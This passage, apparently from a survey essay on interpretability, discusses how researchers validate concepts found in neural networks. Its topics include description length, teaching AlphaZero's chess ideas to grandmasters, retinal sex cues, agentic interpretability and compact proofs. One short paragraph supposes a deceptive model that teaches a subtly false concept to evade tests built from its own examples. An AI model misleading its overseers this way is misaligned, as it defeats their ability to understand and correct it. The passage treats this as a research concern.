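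*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation needed for the search by working with rank-one pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a small language model with 67 million parameters. It allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which the model used about 10,000 overall and about 205 at each token.

Counting active components would not have been enough. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a cheat that creates a separate component for every input, builds each one to produce the right output, and adds one last component so that they all sum to the original weights. Only one component is active at a time, but the result is just a lookup table. A full two-part code would include the length of the enormous list of components, but the methods do not count it. They exclude the cheat with a causal test, which requires that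 the output stay the same when the inactive components are removed, wholly or partly and in any combination.

The decomposition of the language model passes this test only roughly. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly inactive pieces to remove, and measured how much the model's predictions changed, where zero means no change. The measure was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. They do not think perfect robustness is the right goal, because each inactive piece interferes slightly with the output, and a search can remove all the pieces that push it one way and keep all those that push it the other. But they have no principled way to say how much robustness is enough.

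### How many distinctions have short descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues use description length to argue that people can describe only a small part of what a network might represent. They treat a property of a network's internal states as the set of states that have it. If there are infinitely many possible states, some of these sets have no finite description, because all finite descriptions can be numbered in a list and Cantor's theorem implies that no such list can cover every set.

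Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has some finite number *N* of possible states and 2^*N* properties. Every property then has a finite description, because one could list the states that have it, but most properties still have no short description. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the rule that at most 2^*k* things can have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. With only 20 states there are 1,048,576 properties, and at most 1,024 of them, about one in a thousand, can have a description of ten bits or fewer. This proportion shrinks extremely fast as the number of states grows.

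None of this shows that trained models contain concepts that people cannot describe. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these sets are arbitrary, whereas a representation has to track some regularity and take part in the computation.

The size of a network also limits how long the description of such a concept needs to be. If a network uses a distinction, its weights compute that distinction, so the weights plus instructions for reading off the result already describe it. The 67-million-parameter model's weights take up about 134 megabytes at 16 bits each. Some properties need much longer descriptions, but that model cannot be using them. It remains unclear whether the distinctions it does use can be described in a sentence or need something closer to 134 megabytes.

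### Length depends on the language

The main objection to this approach is that an explanation's length depends on the language used to write it. A concept that has its own word takes only a few bits to mention, but may take a paragraph in a language without that word. Measuring explanations in English therefore favours concepts that English speakers already have, which is the bias that counting bits was supposed to remove. Gauderis and colleagues accept that length in a human language is subjective and depends on the reader's goals, prior beliefs and computing power. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's length relative to a background theory.

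The usual defence is the *invariance theorem*, which Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov discovered independently in the 1960s. Let *K*_U(*x*) be the length of the shortest program for *x* in a general-purpose programming language U, and *K*_V(*x*) the same for another such language V. Then

*K*_U(*x*) ≤ *K*_V(*x*) + *c*

where *c* does not depend on *x*. The proof is simple. One can write, in U, an interpreter that runs programs written in V. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest V program gives a U program for *x*, and *c* is the length of the interpreter.

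For short explanations, the constant is too large for the theorem to help. Suppose the interpreters in the two directions take 10,000 bits each. If one explanation is 500 bits long in U and its rival is 900, their order could still be reversed in V. The theorem guarantees the same order in both languages only when the lengths differ by more than 20,000 bits. A dictionary that saves one bit per token over its rival reaches that margin after 20,000 tokens, so the theorem is useful for comparing large dictionaries on a lot of data, but not for choosing between two one-sentence accounts of a feature.

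More data help us choose between explanations only if one fits the data better than the other. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time or blue after it, so "green" and "grue" fit every emerald examined so far equally well, and those emeralds don't favor either. Goodman pointed out that which idea seems more complicated depends on the starting vocabulary. If we start with "green" and "blue", "grue" seems more complicated because its definition mentions a time. But someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (blue before that time or green after it) would have to define "green" as "grue before that time or bleen after it".

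Researchers also have to decide what to count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities that an explanation posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and they warn that these can rank explanations differently. For example, a short program can generate the first million digits of π, even though the string itself is long. Even for a fixed family of models, the measured length depends on the coding scheme. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes two schemes. One adds the bits needed to encode the model's parameters to the bits needed to encode the data using that model. The other predicts each item from the earlier ones, counts more bits the more surprising the item is, and updates the model before moving on. The second usually gives much shorter lengths for the same data.

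### Letting the network supply the language

Bushnaq and colleagues have a good reply to this objection. They argue that a network comes with its own language. An autoencoder or similar tool replaces part of a network with a different kind of machine, so researchers must guess in advance what form the computation takes. Components of the weights, however, always combine into weights that the original network could have had. Gauderis and colleagues likewise measure complexity in terms of the model's own structure instead of in human terms.

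This reply deals with grue fairly well. Suppose a language model uses a single component to treat emeralds as green in texts dated before 2040 and as blue in later ones. Then a grue-like concept belongs in the shortest description of the model, even if it sounds odd in English, because the aim is to describe the model rather than the emeralds. Researchers can test for this behavior now by giving the model texts with later dates. A concept that no human holds would benefit in the same way, since it could be short in the network's terms even if it is long in English.

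The reply is less successful at determining what counts as one concept, because someone has to choose α in Braun and colleagues' formula. Suppose a network has 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits. Two rank-one components are active together on 100 inputs, and only one of them is active on another 100. The researcher can keep them separate or merge them into one component of rank two.

| α | Cost if separate | Cost if merged |
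| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 bits | 4,500 bits | 4,000 bits |
| 20 bits | 9,000 bits | 10,000 bits |

The network is the same in both rows, but its shortest description contains one mechanism in the first row and two in the second. At α = 0, the whole network becomes a single component. Braun and colleagues accept this and describe α as setting the resolution of the decomposition.

Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues note that one rank-one piece can be part of two unrelated circuits, so the simplest piece by this measure may have two different functions. They added a penalty on pieces that the network uses often, to favor splitting them, and chose its form largely by trial and error. They also say that a short description of the weights in use is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, and that nobody yet has a principled general measure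 of how simple a component is.

So the network supplies much of the language, but researchers still choose α and the other penalties. They could limit the effect of those choices by repeating the decomposition over a wide range of penalty values. A component that stayed in one piece across that range would be a better candidate for a concept than one that appeared at a single setting, and researchers could check whether it did so without knowing what the component meant.

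## The view that a concept is validated when it can be taught

Some researchers treat teachability as a test of whether a proposed concept is real. A learner who cannot draw a certain distinction studies examples of it taken from a network, then tries to apply it to new cases. If the learner succeeds, they must have picked up a regularity that extends beyond the examples, because memorising them would not be enough. Unlike the recognition test, which needs a judge who already has the concept, this test does not require anyone to know it beforehand, including whoever chose the examples.

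The teaching does not have to use words. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* points out that people easily make perceptual distinctions they struggle to put into words, such as telling male from female faces. If someone claims to have such a skill, one good reply to a sceptic is to train an apprentice and see whether teacher and apprentice agree about new cases.

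### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Earlier work, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many human chess concepts in the program's network, but Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that humans lack.

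AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that when the search settles on one line of play over another, some concept often accounts for the choice, and that this concept is a direction in the network's activations. They looked for such directions as follows:

1. Take positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagree about the best move. This favours concepts that the program learned late in training.
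2. For each position, record the line of play that the search chose and some lines that it rejected. Discard pairs that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary.
3. Find the smallest vector *v* for which

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

at every step *t*, where *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation at that step of the chosen line and *z*ₜ⁻ is the activation in the rejected line. "Smallest" means that the absolute values of the entries of *v* have the lowest sum, which pushes most of them to zero. If the two lines differ mainly in three of a layer's 16,384 numbers, *v* will tend to use only those three. (Read literally, a vector of zeros also meets the condition, so the search presumably requires some minimum gap.) The inequality is reversed for a concept that the chosen line avoids, such as losing a piece.

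To check the method, they tried a simpler version on concepts that people had already labelled. On new positions, the inequalities held 99% of the time for concepts describing which pieces were on the board, and 92% of the time for strategic themes. Strengthening the vectors for those themes also made AlphaZero better at puzzles about them. This is useful causal evidence for the method, but it concerns familiar themes, not the new concepts.

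### Teaching a network first

The search produced many vectors, some of which represented known concepts or fitted only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each one to another network. For each vector, they collected positions that fitted it, called prototypes, and split them randomly into training and test sets. The student was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of prototypes. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero's choices on the training set, then measured how often the two chose the same move on the test set.

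This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues tie that figure to the 20% limit, so it may mostly count candidates for which they could not find a student that knew little enough about the concept, rather than candidates that students failed to learn.

Comparison students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than students who studied prototypes. However, the students who studied prototypes also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was probably general chess skill rather than the particular concept.

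A second filter removed concepts that seemed to be present in human play. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. From each set they extracted the main directions in which the activations vary. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from *k* of these directions:

novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero directions

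They kept a concept only if this was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 10,000 initial candidates, about 240 would pass the first filter and 175 would pass both.

The novelty score is a reasonable screen, but it compares games, so it can make an idea look new when grandmasters already understand it. They may rarely get to play the idea, or they may avoid it because it is risky against a human opponent.

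### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held world titles. Each of them studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

- In phase 1, they solved puzzles without help.
- In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
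- In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, gives the number of puzzles each player solved.

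| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The journal version has 7 of 15 in the last cell, which would be 47%, but it keeps the 6-point gain that 7 of 16 implies. The preprint reports 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but this counts the phase 1 puzzles again in phase 2. Each score is based on 12 to 16 answers.

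For one of the concepts, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later safely give up the queen for two lesser pieces. In another puzzle, AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn near its own king, which players normally avoid. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not immediately clear exactly what the examples have in common. If the improvement is real, the grandmaster learned to apply something that nobody involved could define, as this view requires.

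It is less certain that the improvement is genuine. The players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51 or 52, improving on 8 of the 13 concepts, staying level on 3 and getting worse on 2. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because 8 whole-number gains, 3 zeros and 2 losses that average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.32. A gain of up to 2.7 standard errors is probably not just luck, but it is much weaker evidence than the printed figure suggests.

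Using AlphaZero's move as the right answer is defensible, since the aim was to learn AlphaZero's concepts, not to find the objectively best move. But a single move is a crude measure of whether someone has a concept. One grandmaster matched AlphaZero's move in phase 1 but missed an important part of the plan behind it. In phase 3, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but then chose another, and the study counted these answers as wrong.

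The most serious weakness is that the grandmasters had no comparison group, although the student networks did. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player may learn only to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gain, though they argue that elite players look for surprising moves anyway. Researchers could test this explanation by showing some players equally surprising AlphaZero moves that have no concept in common, or by testing players on concepts they have not studied. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, which seems right.

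Comparison groups are feasible when the learners are not world champions. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment using guidance in which a language model had put expert tutors' unspoken knowledge into words. Novice tutors were randomly assigned different versions of this guidance and then replied to students' mistakes. The knowledge was human, but the same design would work for a machine's concepts.

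### Telling a patient's sex from the retina

Research on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, shows what can happen when people try to learn a visual distinction from a network. Ophthalmologists had not known that these photographs revealed a patient's sex. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that told male from female eyes with an AUC of 0.97. AUC is the chance that the network rates a random male eye as more likely to be male than a random female eye, so guessing gives 0.5. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.93, and *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.80 in a more varied group of clinic patients.

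Everyone has the concept of sex, but nobody knew which features of the photographs the networks used to predict it. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) lists guesses ranging from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. Dieck and colleagues tested one guess with their own network, which classified sex correctly 82.9% of the time. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches off one of them at random, which might leave a patchwork pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they would lack the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome as female, so the researchers rejected the idea.

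Dieck and colleagues then covered parts of each photograph to see which parts mattered to the network. This led them to the region where the optic nerve enters the eye, where they found that the angles between blood vessels differ by sex. They built an online quiz with a tutorial on this cue, 50 practice images with feedback and 50 test images. The 210 people who completed it averaged 54%. The researchers concluded that the network also used other features that were unknown "or even unconceivable to us".

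A later attempt went better. In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, treated pictures of a network's inner workings as a source of guesses, which they then tested on real eyes:

1. They trained a network on a few thousand photographs.
2. They produced maps of the regions that influenced it, and altered images to look more male or more female to it. From these they wrote down 14 hypotheses.
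3. They measured the relevant features in 100 new photographs. Nine of the 14 differed between the sexes as predicted.
4. They measured those nine again in another 400 photographs, and five held up. Male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and more junctions, more vessel coverage in one quadrant, and a darker area around the optic nerve.

They taught these cues to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs in about 15 minutes, using a short presentation and 50 practice trials with feedback. In a test where participants had to pick the male eye from a pair, the ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9% and the others' from 52.0% to 66.2%.

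A score on pairs measures the same thing as AUC, so people and networks are easy to compare. The trained people scored about 0.66, close to the network they had indirectly learned from, which scored 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. Both were far below the best network, which scored 0.97.

The study taught people to do the network's task, but it is doubtful that they learned the network's concept, since they might do the task by quite different means. Delavari and colleagues showed that the five cues differ between men and women, but not that the network relies on them. To show that, they would have to change the vessels in a photograph and see whether the network's answer changed, or check whether trained people make the same mistakes as the network.

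The cues may not account for everything people learned. In the 400 photographs, each cue separated the sexes by only 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations. If all five cues were independent and normally distributed, a perfect judge using only these cues would pick the male eye of a pair about 65% of the time. Such a judge would probably do worse, because the cues overlap: a longer network of vessels tends to have more branches. Either the test pairs were easier than those photographs, or people also learned something during practice that nobody had described.

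Without a group that practised but never saw the presentation, it is hard to tell which part of the training helped. *From AI to Eye* (2024) reports a small study of another imaging task with a comparison group. Readers who were given heat maps showing the regions a network relied on reached an accuracy of 0.80, and those without them reached 0.74. Only the first group improved significantly on its starting score, but the difference between the groups was not significant. The study suggests that simply knowing the task was possible may have motivated people to learn it.

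### Why failure to learn is weak evidence

The later result is good evidence that people can see sex differences in the retina, though someone who looked only at the 2020 quiz might have concluded that they cannot. Picking from a pair is easier than judging a single image, but under standard assumptions 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single images, still well above 54%. The distinction was the same in both studies, but the teachers had found better cues by the second.

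Delavari and colleagues mention a more striking case. Telling the sex of day-old chicks was thought to require years of experience. The hard part was finding one simple feature that distinguishes the sexes. Once researchers had identified it and explained it to novices, the novices quickly performed as well as professionals.

People can also fail to see a distinction that they can state. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a formula for judging sex from fundus photographs that combines measurements of vessel position, colour and the shape of the optic disc. It reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults, better than the trained people did by eye. So if a learner fails to see the distinction, the explanation of the network could still be correct, and someone could write it down and test it in other ways.

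A grandmaster might also fully understand one of AlphaZero's ideas and sensibly decline to play it, because it would be easy to go wrong later. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero can defend complicated positions that people avoid, because it calculates far more and has no reason to finish a game quickly. A test that counts only moves would record the grandmaster's decision as a failure to learn.

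### Predicting the concept itself

A better test would be to ask learners about the concept directly. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose such a test in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They define *agentic interpretability* as a conversation in which a language model actively helps a person understand it, keeping track of what that person knows and where they are confused. The model might give examples, set quizzes and answer questions. It might also use a made-up word for one of its concepts.

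They define a concept as a function *f* that takes an input *x*, and sometimes an output *y*, and returns a value *c*. The function could capture something familiar, such as whether the model refuses a request, or something unfamiliar, such as whether neuron 1383 fires. After the conversation, the person sees new cases and gives an estimate *ĉ* for each, and the researcher compares each estimate with the true value *c* = *f*(*x*, *y*).

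This is close to simulatability, but the person predicts the concept's value, which may be internal to the model, and not just the model's behavior. One advantage is that nobody needs to know what the concept means to mark the answers, because a program can compute *f*. Another is that the score does not depend on whether the model's explanations were true. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often have little insight into why they behave as they do, but a misleading lesson should lead to poor predictions on new cases.

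The researchers who studied AlphaZero already had a vector for each concept, so instead of grading a grandmaster's moves, they could have shown the grandmaster two lines of play and asked which had more of the concept. A player who understood the concept but preferred a safer move would then get credit for understanding it.

Raw accuracy is a poor measure when the concept is rare. If a neuron fires on 5% of inputs, someone who always says "no" is right 95% of the time. Researchers would need to balance the test cases and include a control, such as trying to teach people a random direction in the same way. If people learned the random direction equally well, their success with the concept would do little to validate it.

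If *f* cannot be computed, Kim and colleagues instead check whether the person gets better at some task, such as by raising their chess rating. This is much weaker evidence. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), citing Shin and colleagues (2023), reports that human Go players improved after AlphaGo and broke away from traditional strategies. The players evidently learned something from the machines, but they could have done so by copying good moves or dropping bad habits. Their improvement therefore does not validate an account of any particular concept.

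As with the "bomb" explanation, a high score may only mean that the learner has a neighbouring concept that gives the same answers on the test cases. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a person learns from a conversation that the model tends to rate flowery responses as good, which helps the person predict its ratings. This rule would fail on a response that was flowery but wrong. *Transferable XAI* (2026) warns that people can overgeneralise in this way when they apply what they learned about one AI system to another.

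The choice of test cases matters most if the model might be deceptive. A deceptive model could teach a concept that matches the real one except where the difference is dangerous, and a test built from the model's own examples would miss this. Kim and colleagues say their approach may not suit such models, and recommend examining the internals directly.

Successfully teaching a concept shows that a learner can acquire a consistent distinction from the model. Researchers still need interventions to show that the model uses that distinction.

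### People and networks as learners

Networks are much more convenient students than people because a researcher can make many identical copies of one, teach each copy something different, and start again if the experiment goes wrong. Human students can't be copied or made to forget what they have learned. By comparing the copies, the researcher can then separate learning a concept from getting better in general. The AlphaZero study used comparison students for this purpose.

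But people may not be able to learn a concept that a network can. The student in that study was an earlier version of its teacher, with the same design and much of the same training, so it may already have had most of what it needed to learn the concepts. Networks can also learn from patterns that people cannot see, as the experiments with imperceptibly altered photographs showed. Schut and colleagues recognise that teaching a network may be inherently different from teaching a person, and that this may be one reason their grandmasters' results varied. Keeping only the concepts that a student network could learn may also have left out the strangest ones.

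People have some advantages over AI models as learners. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) compared how people and four AI models discovered solutions that depended on a hidden causal structure, first in one setting and then in a new one with a related structure. People who had already learned the structure needed 5.0 attempts on average to find their first solution in the new setting, compared with 9.0 for people who had not. None of the models found its first solution there significantly faster with earlier learning than without it. The models that did benefit from earlier learning did so only after finding one solution in the new setting themselves.

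A student network that does well on held-out prototypes may have learned a pattern that works only for positions much like the ones it studied. Testing it in a different setting, such as endgames if it had studied only openings, would be more demanding. Using a student with a different design from the teacher's would help rule out that the student succeeded only because the two share quirks.

A concept might pass all of these tests with networks even though every attempt to teach it to people failed. That would be fairly good evidence of a regular distinction that people do not yet have, though they might still learn it with better teaching.

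## The view that mathematical proof can stand in for recognition

A proof can settle a claim about an exactly defined concept whether or not anyone finds the concept natural. Checking the proof means confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. A program called a *proof checker* can do this for millions of steps without attaching any meaning to the terms. The proof is therefore as secure as one about triangles, even if no human holds the concept.

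Exact definitions are easy to write for a neural network. For example, "the inputs on which structure 907 is above 0.6" is a definite set, because the weights determine the structure's value on every input. A proof also covers every case in its statement, whereas tests that use swaps, simulators or lessons cover only a sample.

Mathematicians have proved that some patterns networks found in mathematical data hold in general, while interpretability researchers have proved statements about the networks. These two kinds of proof support quite different claims, though people sometimes confuse them.

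### A pattern in knots

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, began with a guess that two families of measurements on knots were related. A knot is a closed loop in space, and an *invariant* is a quantity that stays the same however you deform the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric. For example, the space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, which gives it a definite volume. Other invariants are algebraic, such as the *signature*, which is a whole number. Nobody knew of a connection between the signature and the hyperbolic geometry.

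The researchers looked for one as follows:

1. They trained a small network to predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants. On new knots it was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and it was never off by more than 2.
2. They calculated how strongly a small change in each input would affect the network's error, and averaged this over many knots. Three inputs stood out. All three describe a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot, which one can cut open into a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot. The other, μ, runs around it, and is a complex number because it has a direction as well as a length. The three inputs were λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ.
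3. They trained a new network on these three numbers alone, and it did as well as the first.
4. They combined the three into a new quantity, the *natural slope*:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|²

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. A linear model that used only the slope was also right 78% of the time.

Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give two examples of knots whose slope is close to twice their signature. The stevedore knot has λ = 3.93 and μ = 0.72 + 1.02*i*, so its slope is about 1.8, and its signature is 0. A more complicated knot has λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.28 + 0.51*i*, so its slope is about −18.6, and its signature is −8.

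The team first conjectured that the gap between the two is never much larger than the volume. Writing σ for the signature, they expected constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ − slope| < *c*₁ · volume + *c*₂

The conjecture is false, although several large datasets supported it. The researchers generated about 36,000 knots of a special kind to look for counterexamples, and found some.

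A theorem in the knot paper shows what goes wrong. When three strands of a knot that run in the same direction are twisted together through *q* full turns, for large *q* the slope falls by about 9*q* but twice the signature falls by only about 8*q*. The gap between them therefore grows by about one with each turn, while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

The inequality that they eventually proved has an extra factor:

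|2σ − slope| ≤ *c* · volume / *r*³

Here *r* is the *injectivity radius*, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. Heavy twisting creates such a path, so the right-hand side grows and allows a larger gap. The constant *c* must be at least 0.234, and the researchers think 0.3 may be enough. Ordinary knots rarely have a tiny injectivity radius, which is presumably why checking millions of them didn't reveal that the first conjecture was wrong.

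This example shows the value of proof. The first conjecture predicted well on new data and on data from more than one source, yet anyone who stopped there would have accepted a false statement. The proof also didn't require anyone to have the concept of natural slope beforehand. But mathematicians built the definition from familiar parts, so the example concerns a concept that people had lacked but could easily learn.

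### Why the theorem does not show what the network computes

The theorem is about knots, and it would be true even if nobody had trained the network. It doesn't establish what the network does with its inputs, and there is much less evidence about that.

The linear model's equal accuracy does not show that the slope captures everything the network had extracted about the signature, although Davies and Veličković's team takes it to imply this. As with completeness scores, equally accurate predictors can give different answers, and these two could disagree about as many as 44% of the knots. The network might use some other combination of λ and μ that happens to do equally well on this sample.

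A stricter check would compare the two predictors knot by knot. One could also change the inputs of the network that receives only λ and μ. Multiplying both by 1.05 leaves the slope unchanged, so a network that computes the slope should give the same answer. If its answers often changed, it would be computing something else, but the theorem would still hold.

So the theorem doesn't support the claim that the network contains or uses a structure for the slope. It becomes relevant to the network only after someone has shown by other means that a particular unit computes the slope. The theorem would then guarantee, as no amount of testing could, that this unit tracks twice the signature, to within a stated error, on every hyperbolic knot.

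### Murmurations of elliptic curves

Mathematicians can also be confident of a pattern long before they can prove it. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1. For most primes *p*, one defines a number *a*ₚ by counting the solutions when only remainders after division by *p* matter:

*a*ₚ = *p* + 1 − (number of solutions, including one "at infinity")

With *p* = 5 this curve has eight ordinary solutions and the one at infinity, so *a*₅ = 5 + 1 − 9 = −3. Each curve also has a *rank*, which measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are, and a *conductor*, which roughly measures its complexity.

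The pattern appears when one averages the *a*ₚ of many curves of the same rank, with conductors in a given range, and plots the average against *p*. The averages rise and fall in a wave, and the waves for even and odd ranks are roughly mirror images. Their discoverers call them *murmurations*. He, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Murmurations* that standard interpretability tools, such as measures of which inputs a classifier is sensitive to, can detect these waves.

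Most of the proofs so far concern objects related to elliptic curves rather than the curves themselves. Hua and Mok (2026), in *Universal murmuration and Hecke augmentation*, credit Nina Zubrilina with the first unconditional proof, which is about modular forms, and extend it from primes to powers of primes. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but Sawin and Sutherland (2025), in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, point out that the curves are a thin subset of the forms. An average over all the forms can behave quite differently from an average over a thin subset.

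For the curves themselves, Sawin and Sutherland conjecture an explicit formula for the wave, using a different ordering of the curves and a slightly different average. The formula agrees well with their data. They prove a variant in which whole numbers without small prime factors replace primes, and say that a version restricted to primes seems very difficult. They call the prospects for the original ordering, by conductor, "grim". *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) obtains a result about primes, but Sawin and Sutherland note that it depends on other, unproved conjectures.

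Anyone who accepted only patterns that have been proved would have to suspend judgement about murmurations of elliptic curves, which seems unreasonable given how regular the data are. Although a proof is enough to validate a pattern, the lack of one is hardly any evidence against it.

### Proofs about the network itself

A theorem about a network has to start from its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ask whether a correct explanation of a network makes it easier to prove that the network performs well.

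If a network has a finite number of possible inputs, running it on all of them and counting the right answers always proves its accuracy. This proof neither needs nor provides an explanation of how the network works. But if the network works in some simple way, a proof should be able to use that to skip most of the cases. Gross and colleagues therefore grade an explanation by how short a proof it allows and how high an accuracy the proof guarantees.

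They trained 151 small one-layer transformers to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. The networks seemed to work in two steps, first giving more weight to larger numbers and then copying the number with the most weight. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so if the top two numbers are 31 and 30, 31 gets about 77% of the weight the two share.

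To turn this into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that read a network's weights and return a percentage. For each program, they proved that this percentage can't exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Where the explanation leaves something unspecified, the program uses the worst case. A false explanation can therefore make the guarantee low, but not false.

One of the programs saves work by checking only some of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers proved that a network of this kind must be right about an input if it is right about certain simpler ones, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The program checks only those simpler inputs. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

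| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to skip further cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last row omits a refinement based on the finding that some parts of the network barely vary with some of the inputs. The program can treat each such part as an average plus a small remainder, and assume the worst case only for the remainder. This doubles the guarantee with hardly any change in the amount of computation.

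Gross and colleagues also compared networks under proofs of the same length. Some of these proofs assume that the weight on a number depends only on its size. The guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fit this assumption more closely, but even in the clearest case the fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs as a way of scoring any causal explanation for accuracy and simplicity at once. Description length also combines the two, but compact proofs penalise an explanation for its worst possible errors instead of its typical ones. The method is attractive for foreign concepts because the program receives the explanation as data. In principle, another program could generate thousands of explanations in terms that no person would recognise, and keep whichever gave the shortest proof of the highest guarantee.

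### Judging rival accounts of the same networks

The best test of the method so far is a case in which researchers already disagreed. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as a single one. The networks receive two rearrangements and have to output the single equivalent one, so there are 14,400 (120 × 120) possible inputs.

Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued instead that each neuron sorts the rearrangements into classes, called *cosets*, and responds the same way to every member of a class. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the neurons' weights come from a small set of vectors, a structure both accounts had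 missed. Each rearrangement only shuffles these vectors among themselves, much as turning a tetrahedron onto itself only shuffles its corners. For five objects, the simplest such set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

That is hardly an everyday idea, but it has a useful consequence. A network built exactly this way is so symmetrical that if it is right about one input it is right about all 14,400. Wu and colleagues used this in a four-step proof:

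1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to its nearest rival.
3. Find the furthest that the real network's outputs could be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this distance. On those, the real network must be right.

They trained 100 networks, all with a true accuracy of 100% or very near it. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The new account gave guarantees near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for the rest, with an average of 50.4%. It took about a third of the time needed to run every input.

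When Wu and colleagues examined the networks with no guarantee, they found that many did not fit the explanation. Some lacked part of the structure it describes, and in others a quantity it treats as constant varied. Among the 55 networks without these defects, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The researchers say they discovered the gaps in their understanding by trying and failing to prove things.

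Interventions had not exposed the weakness of the coset account. Stander and colleagues had run a series of them, and the results fitted their account. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, and got similar results. For this task at least, a wrong explanation was much more likely to pass an intervention test than to yield a short proof.

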